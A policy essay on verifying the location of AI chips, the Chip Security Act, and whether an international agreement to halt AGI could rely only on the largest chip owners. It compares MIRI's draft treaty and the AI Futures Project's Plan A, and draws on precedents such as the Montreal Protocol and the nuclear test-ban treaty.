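The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few staff and no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after export, according to experts interviewed by AI Frontiers and by Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act would require companies to check where their exported chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced a House version on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

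The bill would require advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before companies export or transfer them abroad. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be a timed location check, but the Commerce Department could also accept periodic inspections or statements from the companies. Companies would have to tell BIS if a check failed to confirm that a chip was still where it was allowed to be, or if they found signs of tampering.

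The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares that version with the original.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Companies must report diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
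| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

If the March version became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors came. In a law journal note, Shao (2026) criticises the bill's ambiguous wording and lack of enforcement mechanisms, and argues that it could harm the American chip industry without improving security.

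The most useful provision for an international agreement would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. The March version of the bill makes this optional. Without those records, officials would hear about chips that failed a check but would have no count of the rest. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, presents this limit on what officials know as protection against government surveillance, because companies would hold the location data and contact officials only about suspected problems. Even complete records would leave out chips that stayed in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

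The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise. According to Bot Mutiny, Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

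Foster's account is second-hand, but other evidence supports it. In 2025, independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him that the technology to track chips was readily available. Nvidia has also confirmed that Fleet Intelligence, a product customers use to monitor their chips, can indicate which country the chips are in, though it would not say whether the product could help prevent smuggling. Fleet Intelligence is for willing customers and does not have to withstand cheating, so the association is right that nobody has tested compulsory tracking at scale.

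But "infeasible" is an overstatement. The March text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, and it allows inspections, which need no new technology. That wording protects companies from impossible demands, but it could also let them choose a check that catches few smugglers.

The Chip Security Act's chances of passing improved a great deal in December 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so negotiators often attach other legislation to it. The text released on December 8 includes the Chip Security Act, as AIAIAI.FYI reports in *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*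 (2026). It also includes two related measures that would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

The House could vote on the defense bill within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in the article, says the legislation would also ban exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, for 18 months. It would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, so a later administration could not simply drop the kind of control that BIS introduced in November.

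Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A chip could not connect until its licence had been verified, so a missing chip would stop being useful even if nobody found it.

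## The argument that only large chip owners need to join an agreement

An agreement to stop work on AGI or superintelligence would be easier to negotiate if only a few governments had to sign it. The argument that a few would be enough goes like this:

1. Building AGI takes at least N chips.
2. Only a few actors have N chips.
3. Those few can keep everyone else below N.
4. If an outsider tried to build AGI anyway, they would notice in time to stop it.
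5. Therefore an agreement among those few is enough.

Proposals for a deal between the United States and China usually rely on some version of the argument that only large chip owners need to join. One example is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as basically an arms control deal between the two countries.

The choice of N affects the premises in opposite ways. If N is 1,000, it is fairly easy to believe that nobody can build AGI with fewer chips, but thousands of owners may have that many. If N is a million, very few actors have enough, but someone might build AGI with fewer.

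### Whether AGI needs a minimum number of chips

Past training runs show how many chips were enough, but the argument depends on showing that fewer would not be, which is harder to prove. For example, training GPT-6 Astra took as much computation as 272,000 H100s can do in 100 days. That doesn't show that nobody could have built an equally good model with 50,000.

The best evidence for a minimum ownership threshold is that many people with few chips want to build leading models but have not managed to. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used proper AI chips. No government could secretly enlist enough ordinary devices to train a frontier model, because doing so would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers,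 according to a Plan A estimate cited in the same article.

However, the minimum falls as methods improve. In MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that it falls threefold a year, but they are especially concerned about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once. Officials could plan for a steady decline, but they might get little warning of a jump.

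MIRI would ban the research that lowers N. It would also let a technical body change the agreement's thresholds immediately in an emergency, for 30 days unless the governing council objected. That would help restrict members, but if a breakthrough cut N from 100,000 to 14,000, the new threshold would not bind states that had 14,000 chips and had never signed the agreement.

### How the list of necessary members grows

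The table applies four values of N to a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents. The costs are based on Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The maximum number of holders is the world stock divided by N, but the true number is much lower because the largest companies own far more than N.

| N | Cost of N H100s | Maximum number of holders | Firms that own N | Countries with N on their territory |
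|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $31 billion | 40 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX; probably Oracle | United States and China; at most seven others |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 400 | Those six; almost certainly CoreWeave; probably Huawei and other Chinese firms; an unknown number of others | United States and China; at most about 70 others |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 4,000 | Perhaps hundreds, mostly unidentified | Unknown, probably dozens |
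| 1,000 | $31 million | 40,000 | Perhaps thousands, including universities and ordinary companies | Unknown, possibly most |

The argument looks good at a threshold of one million H100-equivalents. All six firms above it are American, so one government could bind them. Counting chips by use rather than ownership would add OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also American. No single Chinese company is known to own that many chips, but China as a whole has more, so the American and Chinese governments together would cover every known holder.

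Other countries may join them soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced data centres totalling 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that ratio, each of these countries would pass a million if companies built half of what they have announced. Many large projects fail, though. The Emirates are the most likely to succeed, judging by a model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In that model, the speed of getting a data centre running matters more to investors than energy prices or tax breaks, and the Emirates and the United States rank highest.

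At a threshold of 100,000 chips, public data are no longer good enough to list every owner. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, so the site is right at the threshold. For other firms, the data give only an upper limit on how many reach it. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned enough chips for at most 11 of them to have 100,000 each, and smaller or unknown owners elsewhere had enough for at most 34. The world's stock of chips has doubled since then, so the full list could have anywhere from about ten owners to about a hundred.

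The figures for countries are worse. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks ten countries with a combined total of 79 million H100-equivalents, about four times what chip makers had sold by the end of that year. The ranking presumably includes unbuilt sites. It also lists China at only 400,000, about a third of Epoch AI's figure, the United Kingdom at 120,000, Finland at 72,000 and Germany at 51,000. If it undercounts those three countries by the same factor as China, all of them have more than 100,000.

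Another difficulty is that American companies own many of the chips in other countries. A government outside the agreement could quickly pass the threshold by seizing a foreign company's data centre. For states, the chips on their territory therefore matter more than the chips their companies own.

If N is 10,000 chips or fewer, it is no longer practical to list the countries that must join. A thousand H100s cost about as much as an office building, and nobody has a register of who owns that many. If N is 1,000, an agreement would need nearly every country.

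The rows of the table also give a rough timeline. If AGI required a million chips today and methods became three times as efficient each year, it would require 100,000 chips after just over two years and 10,000 after a little over four. The world's stock of chips would also keep growing. An agreement between two governments might cover every owner with enough chips to build AGI when they signed it, but miss dozens of such owners before the end of the decade.

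### Why the chip suppliers have to join

Members could slow this growth by refusing to sell chips to outsiders. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and most of them are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Making the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
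| Making other equipment and chemicals | Tokyo Electron and many others | Japan, United States |
| Making the processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence and includes a draft treaty. Most AI chips are made with one family of TSMC processes, which probably only two or three plants can run.

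These suppliers may be necessary even if they own few AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so 100,000 is about a day and a half of sales. If Taiwan stayed outside the agreement and let TSMC sell freely, a buyer could reach 100,000 with an order too small for others in the market to notice. The Dutch government controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, which would let a country make chips for decades, whereas a chip is useful for only a few years. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website therefore has stricter rules for selling chipmaking equipment than for selling chips. Otherwise a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

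American export law already covers chips that TSMC makes with American technology, so Washington could arguably cut off outsiders without any other country signing on. It has done so for years, with some friction. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the 2022 controls drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and that both still resist parts of them. Besides a ban on sales, an agreement would also need inspectors to compare records inside Taiwanese and Korean factories, which American law does not give them the right to enter.

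Taiwan's membership would be difficult to arrange because China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would probably not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. Taiwan could take part without being treated as one, as it does in other international arrangements. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites although Taiwan is not a member.

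If the suppliers did join, they could stop an outsider from buying more chips, but the outsider would keep the ones it had. MIRI expects those chips to matter less over time as they break down and become obsolete. Obsolescence puts an owner at a commercial disadvantage, but it doesn't make the chips slower. If 10% of the chips failed each year, 73% would be left after three years. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, the remaining chips could do as much as nearly 20 times the original number could with the original methods. MIRI's expectation therefore depends on the research ban to limit such improvements.

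Smuggling is the other weakness. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that members could ban the production of new AI chips altogether if they could not prevent smuggling. They would then also lose all the harmless uses of those chips.

### China's own chips

Foreign suppliers cannot keep China below N, because China makes its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) predicts that Huawei will remain about four years behind until 2030. But N is an absolute number, so Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's doesn't affect whether China can reach it. At its estimated 2026 rate, Huawei would make 100,000 H100-equivalents in about six weeks.

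Much of this output depends on foreign parts. Before the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million units, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce little more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and about a million in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030.

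Huawei also relies on a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, that cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Huawei hopes to make up for this by stacking circuits vertically, which it calls LogicFolding. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to use the technique to make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, three years after TSMC expects to make its own. Epoch AI does not expect LogicFolding in Huawei's AI chips before 2030.

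These production figures probably overstate what China could train. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's chips, and it went back to Nvidia. China would still have to be a member at any of the four values of N, both because of the chips it owns and because it could supply chips to others. It has none to spare for now, and *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. But if Huawei made 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030, exporting 1% of them would give an outsider 120,000.

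### Noticing in time, and acting

Inspectors have no right to enter a country that has not joined. Members would have to rely on satellites, suppliers' records, spies and whistleblowers, and MIRI proposes offering the whistleblowers asylum.

Members would also have to act quickly, because an outsider with 100,000 H100s could complete an Astra-sized training run in nine months, and one with a million could do it in less than a month. Sanctions often take years to work, if they work at all. MIRI therefore proposes to escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats countries that pursue dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, one such failure could kill everyone. Few governments would attack a data centre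 in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so every nuclear-armed state that could acquire N chips would have to join.

Members could also break the agreement. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the collapse of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project. An agreement among a few large owners is especially vulnerable to collapse, because any member that left would already have enough chips to race ahead. Under MIRI's draft, a departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, but a government that had decided to race might refuse.

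### How non-members can undermine an agreement

MIRI does not think that a deal between the largest owners would be enough without enforcement elsewhere. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI also argues that an agreement can work before every country has joined. This is consistent with a halt that extends to all countries, because members would enforce it in those that had not signed.

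Non-members could create problems even if they owned few chips. A company in a member state might secretly move banned research to a country with no inspectors. Researchers might emigrate, and since few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful would help a rival programme a great deal. Firms outside the agreement could sell AI services more cheaply because they would not have to pay for compliance. Companies in member states would then lobby their governments to leave, and those in undecided states would lobby against joining. Members would also have to pay to monitor every country that stayed out, which would be hardest on small countries at the start.

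MIRI has a convincing answer to the concern that cheaper rivals outside the agreement would undercut companies inside it. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members and refuse to sell them chips. A company needs many chips to serve millions of customers, so a rival without access to them could not undercut anyone for long.

Research and emigration are harder to control. In Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball asks whether a deal between the United States and China would require capital controls to stop American investors from funding chip factories and laboratories in other countries, and whether the United States would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers. MIRI's draft would make it illegal for people in member states to fund banned research anywhere, or to host, teach or equip it. For researchers,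 MIRI proposes milder measures than revoking passports. Governments would discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to certain countries, pay for them to move into safer work, and threaten to arrest anyone who did banned research abroad.

These measures would deter most people, but denying chips to a country would do little to stop the research of the few who moved there anyway. Much algorithmic research needs only a handful of chips, so a small group of emigrants could lower N for everyone, including states with more chips than their new home. MIRI accepts that research outside the agreement could eventually cancel out the members' advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a country with little compute many years.

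Most countries would probably have good reasons to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares a country that stayed out to attract AI developers with a tax haven. The countries that make the chips would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their own companies and security. Companies need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, so the threat of losing access would be a strong incentive to join. The incentive would be weaker for a country that already had N chips and wanted to build AGI once, and it would stop working if China stayed out and began exporting chips.

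### Treaties that depend on who joins

Earlier treaties have used thresholds to decide when they take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations, and all of them must ratify it before it enters into force. Thirty years later, it is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The list was meant to include every state that might be able to build a bomb, but requiring all of them to ratify also lets any one of them block the treaty.

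The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set its threshold for taking effect as a share of world consumption instead. It needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of 1986 consumption, and it took effect in January 1989. Members then had to stop trading in these chemicals with non-members. Developing countries that used little got ten extra years to comply and, later, a fund to help pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

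The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 parties with at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to enter into force. It did so in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, partly because each country sets its own target. The United States, with about 18% of emissions, has left twice, and the agreement has stayed in force. A similar rule worked less well for the earlier Kyoto Protocol. When the United States refused to ratify it, the protocol could not reach the required share of emissions without Russia, and it took more than seven years to enter into force.

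The share of the world's chips covered by an agreement would be a poor test of whether it could work. The United States hosts about 72% of the world's AI compute, so it could meet a two-thirds rule by itself. Even if China joined, the rest of the world would still have about 70 times N, if N is 100,000. The share also depends on how compute is measured. Europe 2031 notes that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute by speed but 11.5% by power consumption, because their chips are less efficient.

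Share-based thresholds suit agreements on the ozone layer and the climate because each country's emissions add to the damage. If countries responsible for two-thirds of emissions stop, they prevent roughly two-thirds of the harm. With AGI, one developer outside the agreement could be enough to cause the harm, so the problem is more like nuclear testing, where every capable state matters. But copying the test ban treaty's list of states that must ratify would let any one of those states block the agreement.

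The Montreal Protocol is a better model. A chip agreement could take effect once the United States, China and the main suppliers ratified it, and then use trade rules to bring in everyone else. Those first members could stop most new chips from reaching outsiders, though they would still have to deal with the chips outsiders already have.

### What is owed to states below the threshold

States with few chips could stay out and avoid inspections, but they could also lose access to AI. Under the draft on If Anyone Builds It, members could sell chips only to other members, and they might also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely. A hospital system in a non-member state could lose its AI services even if the country had never owned 1,000 chips. In practice, such a country would have to join an agreement whose terms were written by others.

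Many governments already suspect that American chip rules serve American interests. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim of the AI Diffusion Rule was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure and standards before China could offer an alternative. An agreement that let the United States and China keep developing AI while denying chips to other countries would deserve the same suspicion. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused decades of resentment because five states kept their nuclear weapons and have not achieved the disarmament they promised to negotiate.

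MIRI's draft is fairer in one important way, because it would require the United States and China to stop too. It would also give members access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. But the council governing the agreement would start with only the United States and China. People in countries without chips would be in as much danger from superintelligence as Americans and Chinese, so their governments have a strong claim to a say in when the halt ends.

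Countries below the threshold also have a claim to some growth in their chip holdings. A freeze would fix the American share at 72% indefinitely, whereas the Montreal Protocol let developing countries increase their use of ozone-depleting chemicals for a time. But if 70 countries each built up to 90,000 chips under an N of 100,000, they would have 6.3 million between them, and any two could pass the threshold by pooling their chips. Guaranteeing these countries the use of chips in monitored data centres would be safer, but they would then depend on the members that ran those centres not to cut them off.

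## Proposed agreements led by the United States and China

The United States and China host about 82% of the world's AI compute, and several proposals would have these two governments write the rules and bring in other countries later. In November 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted the forerunner of these proposals, a treaty that would ban the development of any AI system using more than an agreed amount of computation, known as a global compute cap. Later proposals would also control chips, because governments cannot enforce a limit on training unless they know who has enough chips to exceed it.

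### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, members would stop all work towards superintelligence until researchers had learned to make it safe, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models, but the agreement would limit the number of operations used in new training. MIRI's *Summary* gives the limits.

| Training | Rule |
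|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are far below the amount of computation now used to train leading models. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million at $2 per H100-hour. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations, and GPT-6 Astra about 940 times as many. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because better methods will let a run of 10²⁴ operations produce a more powerful system by the time an agreement takes effect.

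A developer planning a training run between the two main compute limits would have to submit its code, data and estimated FLOP to a new Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the body could halt it later if partial results looked alarming. Inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved training methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned research.

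The possession threshold is 16 H100-equivalents. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The notes to a parallel treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explain how clusters might be consolidated. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors present. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. To find the clusters, governments would require owners to report them, search sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. A facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not tell what its chips were doing.

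The council in charge would initially include only the United States and China and would decide unanimously. A member accused of a violation would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed the violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions. A member with credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence could also act against them alone, attacking their facilities only as a last resort. The attacker would have to state its reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stopped.

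This would probably work against a small country. It looks much weaker between the two founders, because the council decides unanimously and so apparently cannot find either of them in violation without that country's own vote. The council also approves short-notice inspections. If American spies found a hidden Chinese cluster and China refused an inspection, the United States would have to act alone. The draft partly accounts for this by committing both countries to check on each other with their own intelligence services.

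The technical body could update most definitions, and it would test new models, mostly in secret, to see whether the training limits were still low enough. Its emergency changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council agreed to keep them, so a country with a veto could block them and reopen a loophole it benefited from. More fundamental changes would need an amendment, and members would review the whole agreement every three years.

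Scher and colleagues considered going further by decommissioning all AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, and accepted that this would let a violator move much faster.

### The dispute over sixteen chips

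Sixteen H100s fill two of Nvidia's standard servers, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold was set at this number mainly because of how long such a cluster would take to reach the training limits. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed, which the notes on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies call realistic but optimistic, it would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak, reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years. An owner could therefore secretly do a run that inspectors ought to monitor, but a banned run would be impractical.

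The notes also say that very few individuals own sixteen H100s and that a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. They say officials might later have to lower the limit to eight. Faster chips have already made it tighter in practice, since a single server with eight B300s counts as 20 H100-equivalents.

An obvious objection is that sixteen is far too low. The final training run for the first AGI would probably take at least a few hundred thousand H100s for 100 days. A limit of sixteen would bring university departments and ordinary companies under international inspection, and it would be very hard to enforce. The notes concede that finding sites with fewer than 100 chips "may start to become quite difficult". In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says governments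 need not track down start-ups "with their little server", because rapid progress is very hard with so little compute.

The reply is that the chip limit has to match the training ban, because an unmonitored owner of 1,000 H100s could break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The table uses MIRI's two-year margin to show what chip limit would match a ban at a higher FLOP threshold. The last column applies the notes' rough judgements about which sites governments could find.

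| Training ban | Cluster that would need two years to reach it | How hard a site of that size is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | Probably very hard |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 160 H100s | Probably hard |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,600 H100s | Unclear |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16,000 H100s | Probably fairly easy |

The disagreement is therefore about the training ban. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, just above the size of Astra's run, would stop developers from training on a larger scale than they do now. The accompanying chip limit would be a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and inspectors could find most violators from satellite images.

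A higher limit would remain effective only if methods stopped improving. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, 10²⁴ operations would be enough to match Astra in a little over six years, or in less than four if it fell sixfold. By then, someone with sixteen H100s could complete the training run undetected in two years. If the ban on research cut progress to a tenth of its current rate, as Scher has guessed it might, the same decline would take about 60 years. MIRI's low limit is therefore mostly a safeguard in case its own research ban fails. Governments that expected the ban to work could reasonably choose a limit of hundreds or a few thousand chips, which would be less intrusive and easier to check.

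Members could also start with a high limit and lower it in stages. The notes suggest that they might declare and centralise all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30 days. Inspectors would begin with the sites that could train a dangerous model soonest. However, owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

An owner at MIRI's limit could run a stolen superintelligent model if developers compressed it as far as Dean expected. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft works only if the halt begins before anyone has trained such a model. After that, governments would also need more invasive controls on running models.

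### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario for how a deal between the United States and China could go. Its *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while AI keeps improving at closer to its historical pace.

In the scenario, an American president decides to seek a deal with China in 2028 or 2029, and the two countries have the monitoring equipment in place by 2030. In the early 2030s, they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts in every field and use enormous numbers of copies to work on making superintelligence safe. If that work isn't finished by 2040, the pause can continue.

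This timetable may already be too slow, because a deal that a president proposed in 2028 could come after the full automation of AI research, which it was supposed to control. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for that automation was the end of 2028, and the project's forecasts have since moved earlier.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the two governments gain control of AI chips. They would order the few companies that design and make the chips to supply only licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check. They would also trace nearly all existing chips and move them to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country could audit. The post's writer contributed some of the scenario's text but speaks only personally. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that the continuing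 cost would be perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

Data centres that serve customers would keep their users' activity private, but those that train models would publish logs of everything they did. Kokotajlo thinks publication would work better than monthly visits from auditors, because a company could do a lot of forbidden work between visits and a few officials might not recognise dangerous training presented as safety research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies instead on inspectors, who would identify the largest computing jobs and check whether those jobs were advancing AI capabilities. Inspections could probably start sooner, since they need trained people more than new equipment, but they would be vulnerable to the deception Kokotajlo describes.

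### The chips Plan A would miss

Plan A estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The table shows what the other 1.5% would amount to, based on the plan's assumption of a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Untracked | Time for an Astra-sized run on all of them |
|---|---|---|
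| 20 million (end of 2025) | 300,000 | 3 months |
| 40 million (autumn 2026) | 600,000 | 45 days |
| 200 million (start of 2029) | 3 million | 9 days |

Once a deal began, every new chip would go to a monitored site, so the number of untracked chips would stop growing. A deal in 2029 would leave five times as many untracked chips as a deal now, even if inspectors were equally thorough.

No single government would hold all the untracked chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute, or 200,000 H100-equivalents today and a million in 2029. Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% figure to China's chips alone. China has about 4 million H100-equivalents, so only 60,000 would be untracked. An agreement would have to specify whether a percentage refers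 to the world's chips or to one country's, because the difference can change the result tenfold.

Current chip smuggling suggests that 98.5% is ambitious. Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or 1.4% to 8% of the world's stock. Even the low end would use up nearly all of Plan A's 1.5% margin. But most of the companies using those chips are in China, and Beijing could find many of them if it wanted to. A joint search could find many more smuggled chips than American officials can now, provided that Beijing was not hiding chips itself.

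Plan A calculates that a secret project with the leftover chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous, even though the leading companies in the scenario are only about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins. The secret project would take longer because it would have much less computing power. The secret Chinese project in the scenario, located under a hydroelectric power station, has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the world has 200 million, about half of them used for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing power for research.

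A secret project with a 200th of the compute might take ten years to do a year's work, but nobody has good evidence for that ratio. If the cut in compute slowed research only fivefold, the project would finish in five years, well before 2040. Publishing research would also help a secret project. Plan A estimates that such a project could use 38% of the progress made under full publication, compared with 7% if researchers and auditors worked in long-term isolation. Full publication would give outsiders about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, while isolation would give them almost none.

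Kokotajlo replies to people who think a small secret project would move quickly that if someone could reach superintelligence in two years with 100,000 chips, the largest companies could do it in a few months with theirs, so the present race would be even more dangerous than it looks. This is a good argument for slowing the large companies, but it does not support Plan A's ten-year timeline. If 100,000 chips were enough, governments would need limits closer to MIRI's.

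### If the deal breaks down

Members of Plan A would keep building data centres, so if the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more compute to race with than when it began. To prevent this, the plan makes new data centres easy for the other side to destroy. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it could not defend them against China, and China could build its new ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each side would wreck its own chips before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance.

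Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and overlooks their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could volunteer, and that Mongolia might welcome the jobs and influence. Friedman's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side's weapons would survive a first strike, whereas a rival could easily destroy these data centres. During a false alarm, each side might therefore rush to attack first. Remote shutdown would at least be less violent than seizing territory, but a government would have to trust that its rival could not switch off its chips by mistake or as blackmail.

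The risk of collapse also affects how long a halt should last. Plan A estimates a 50% chance that a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, compared with about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake it. If the 50% risk per decade stayed constant, a 30-year halt would have only a one-in-eight chance of surviving intact. That is a serious problem for MIRI's plan, which might need decades. The START treaties offer some encouragement, since they limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about 30 years before the last one expired in 2026.

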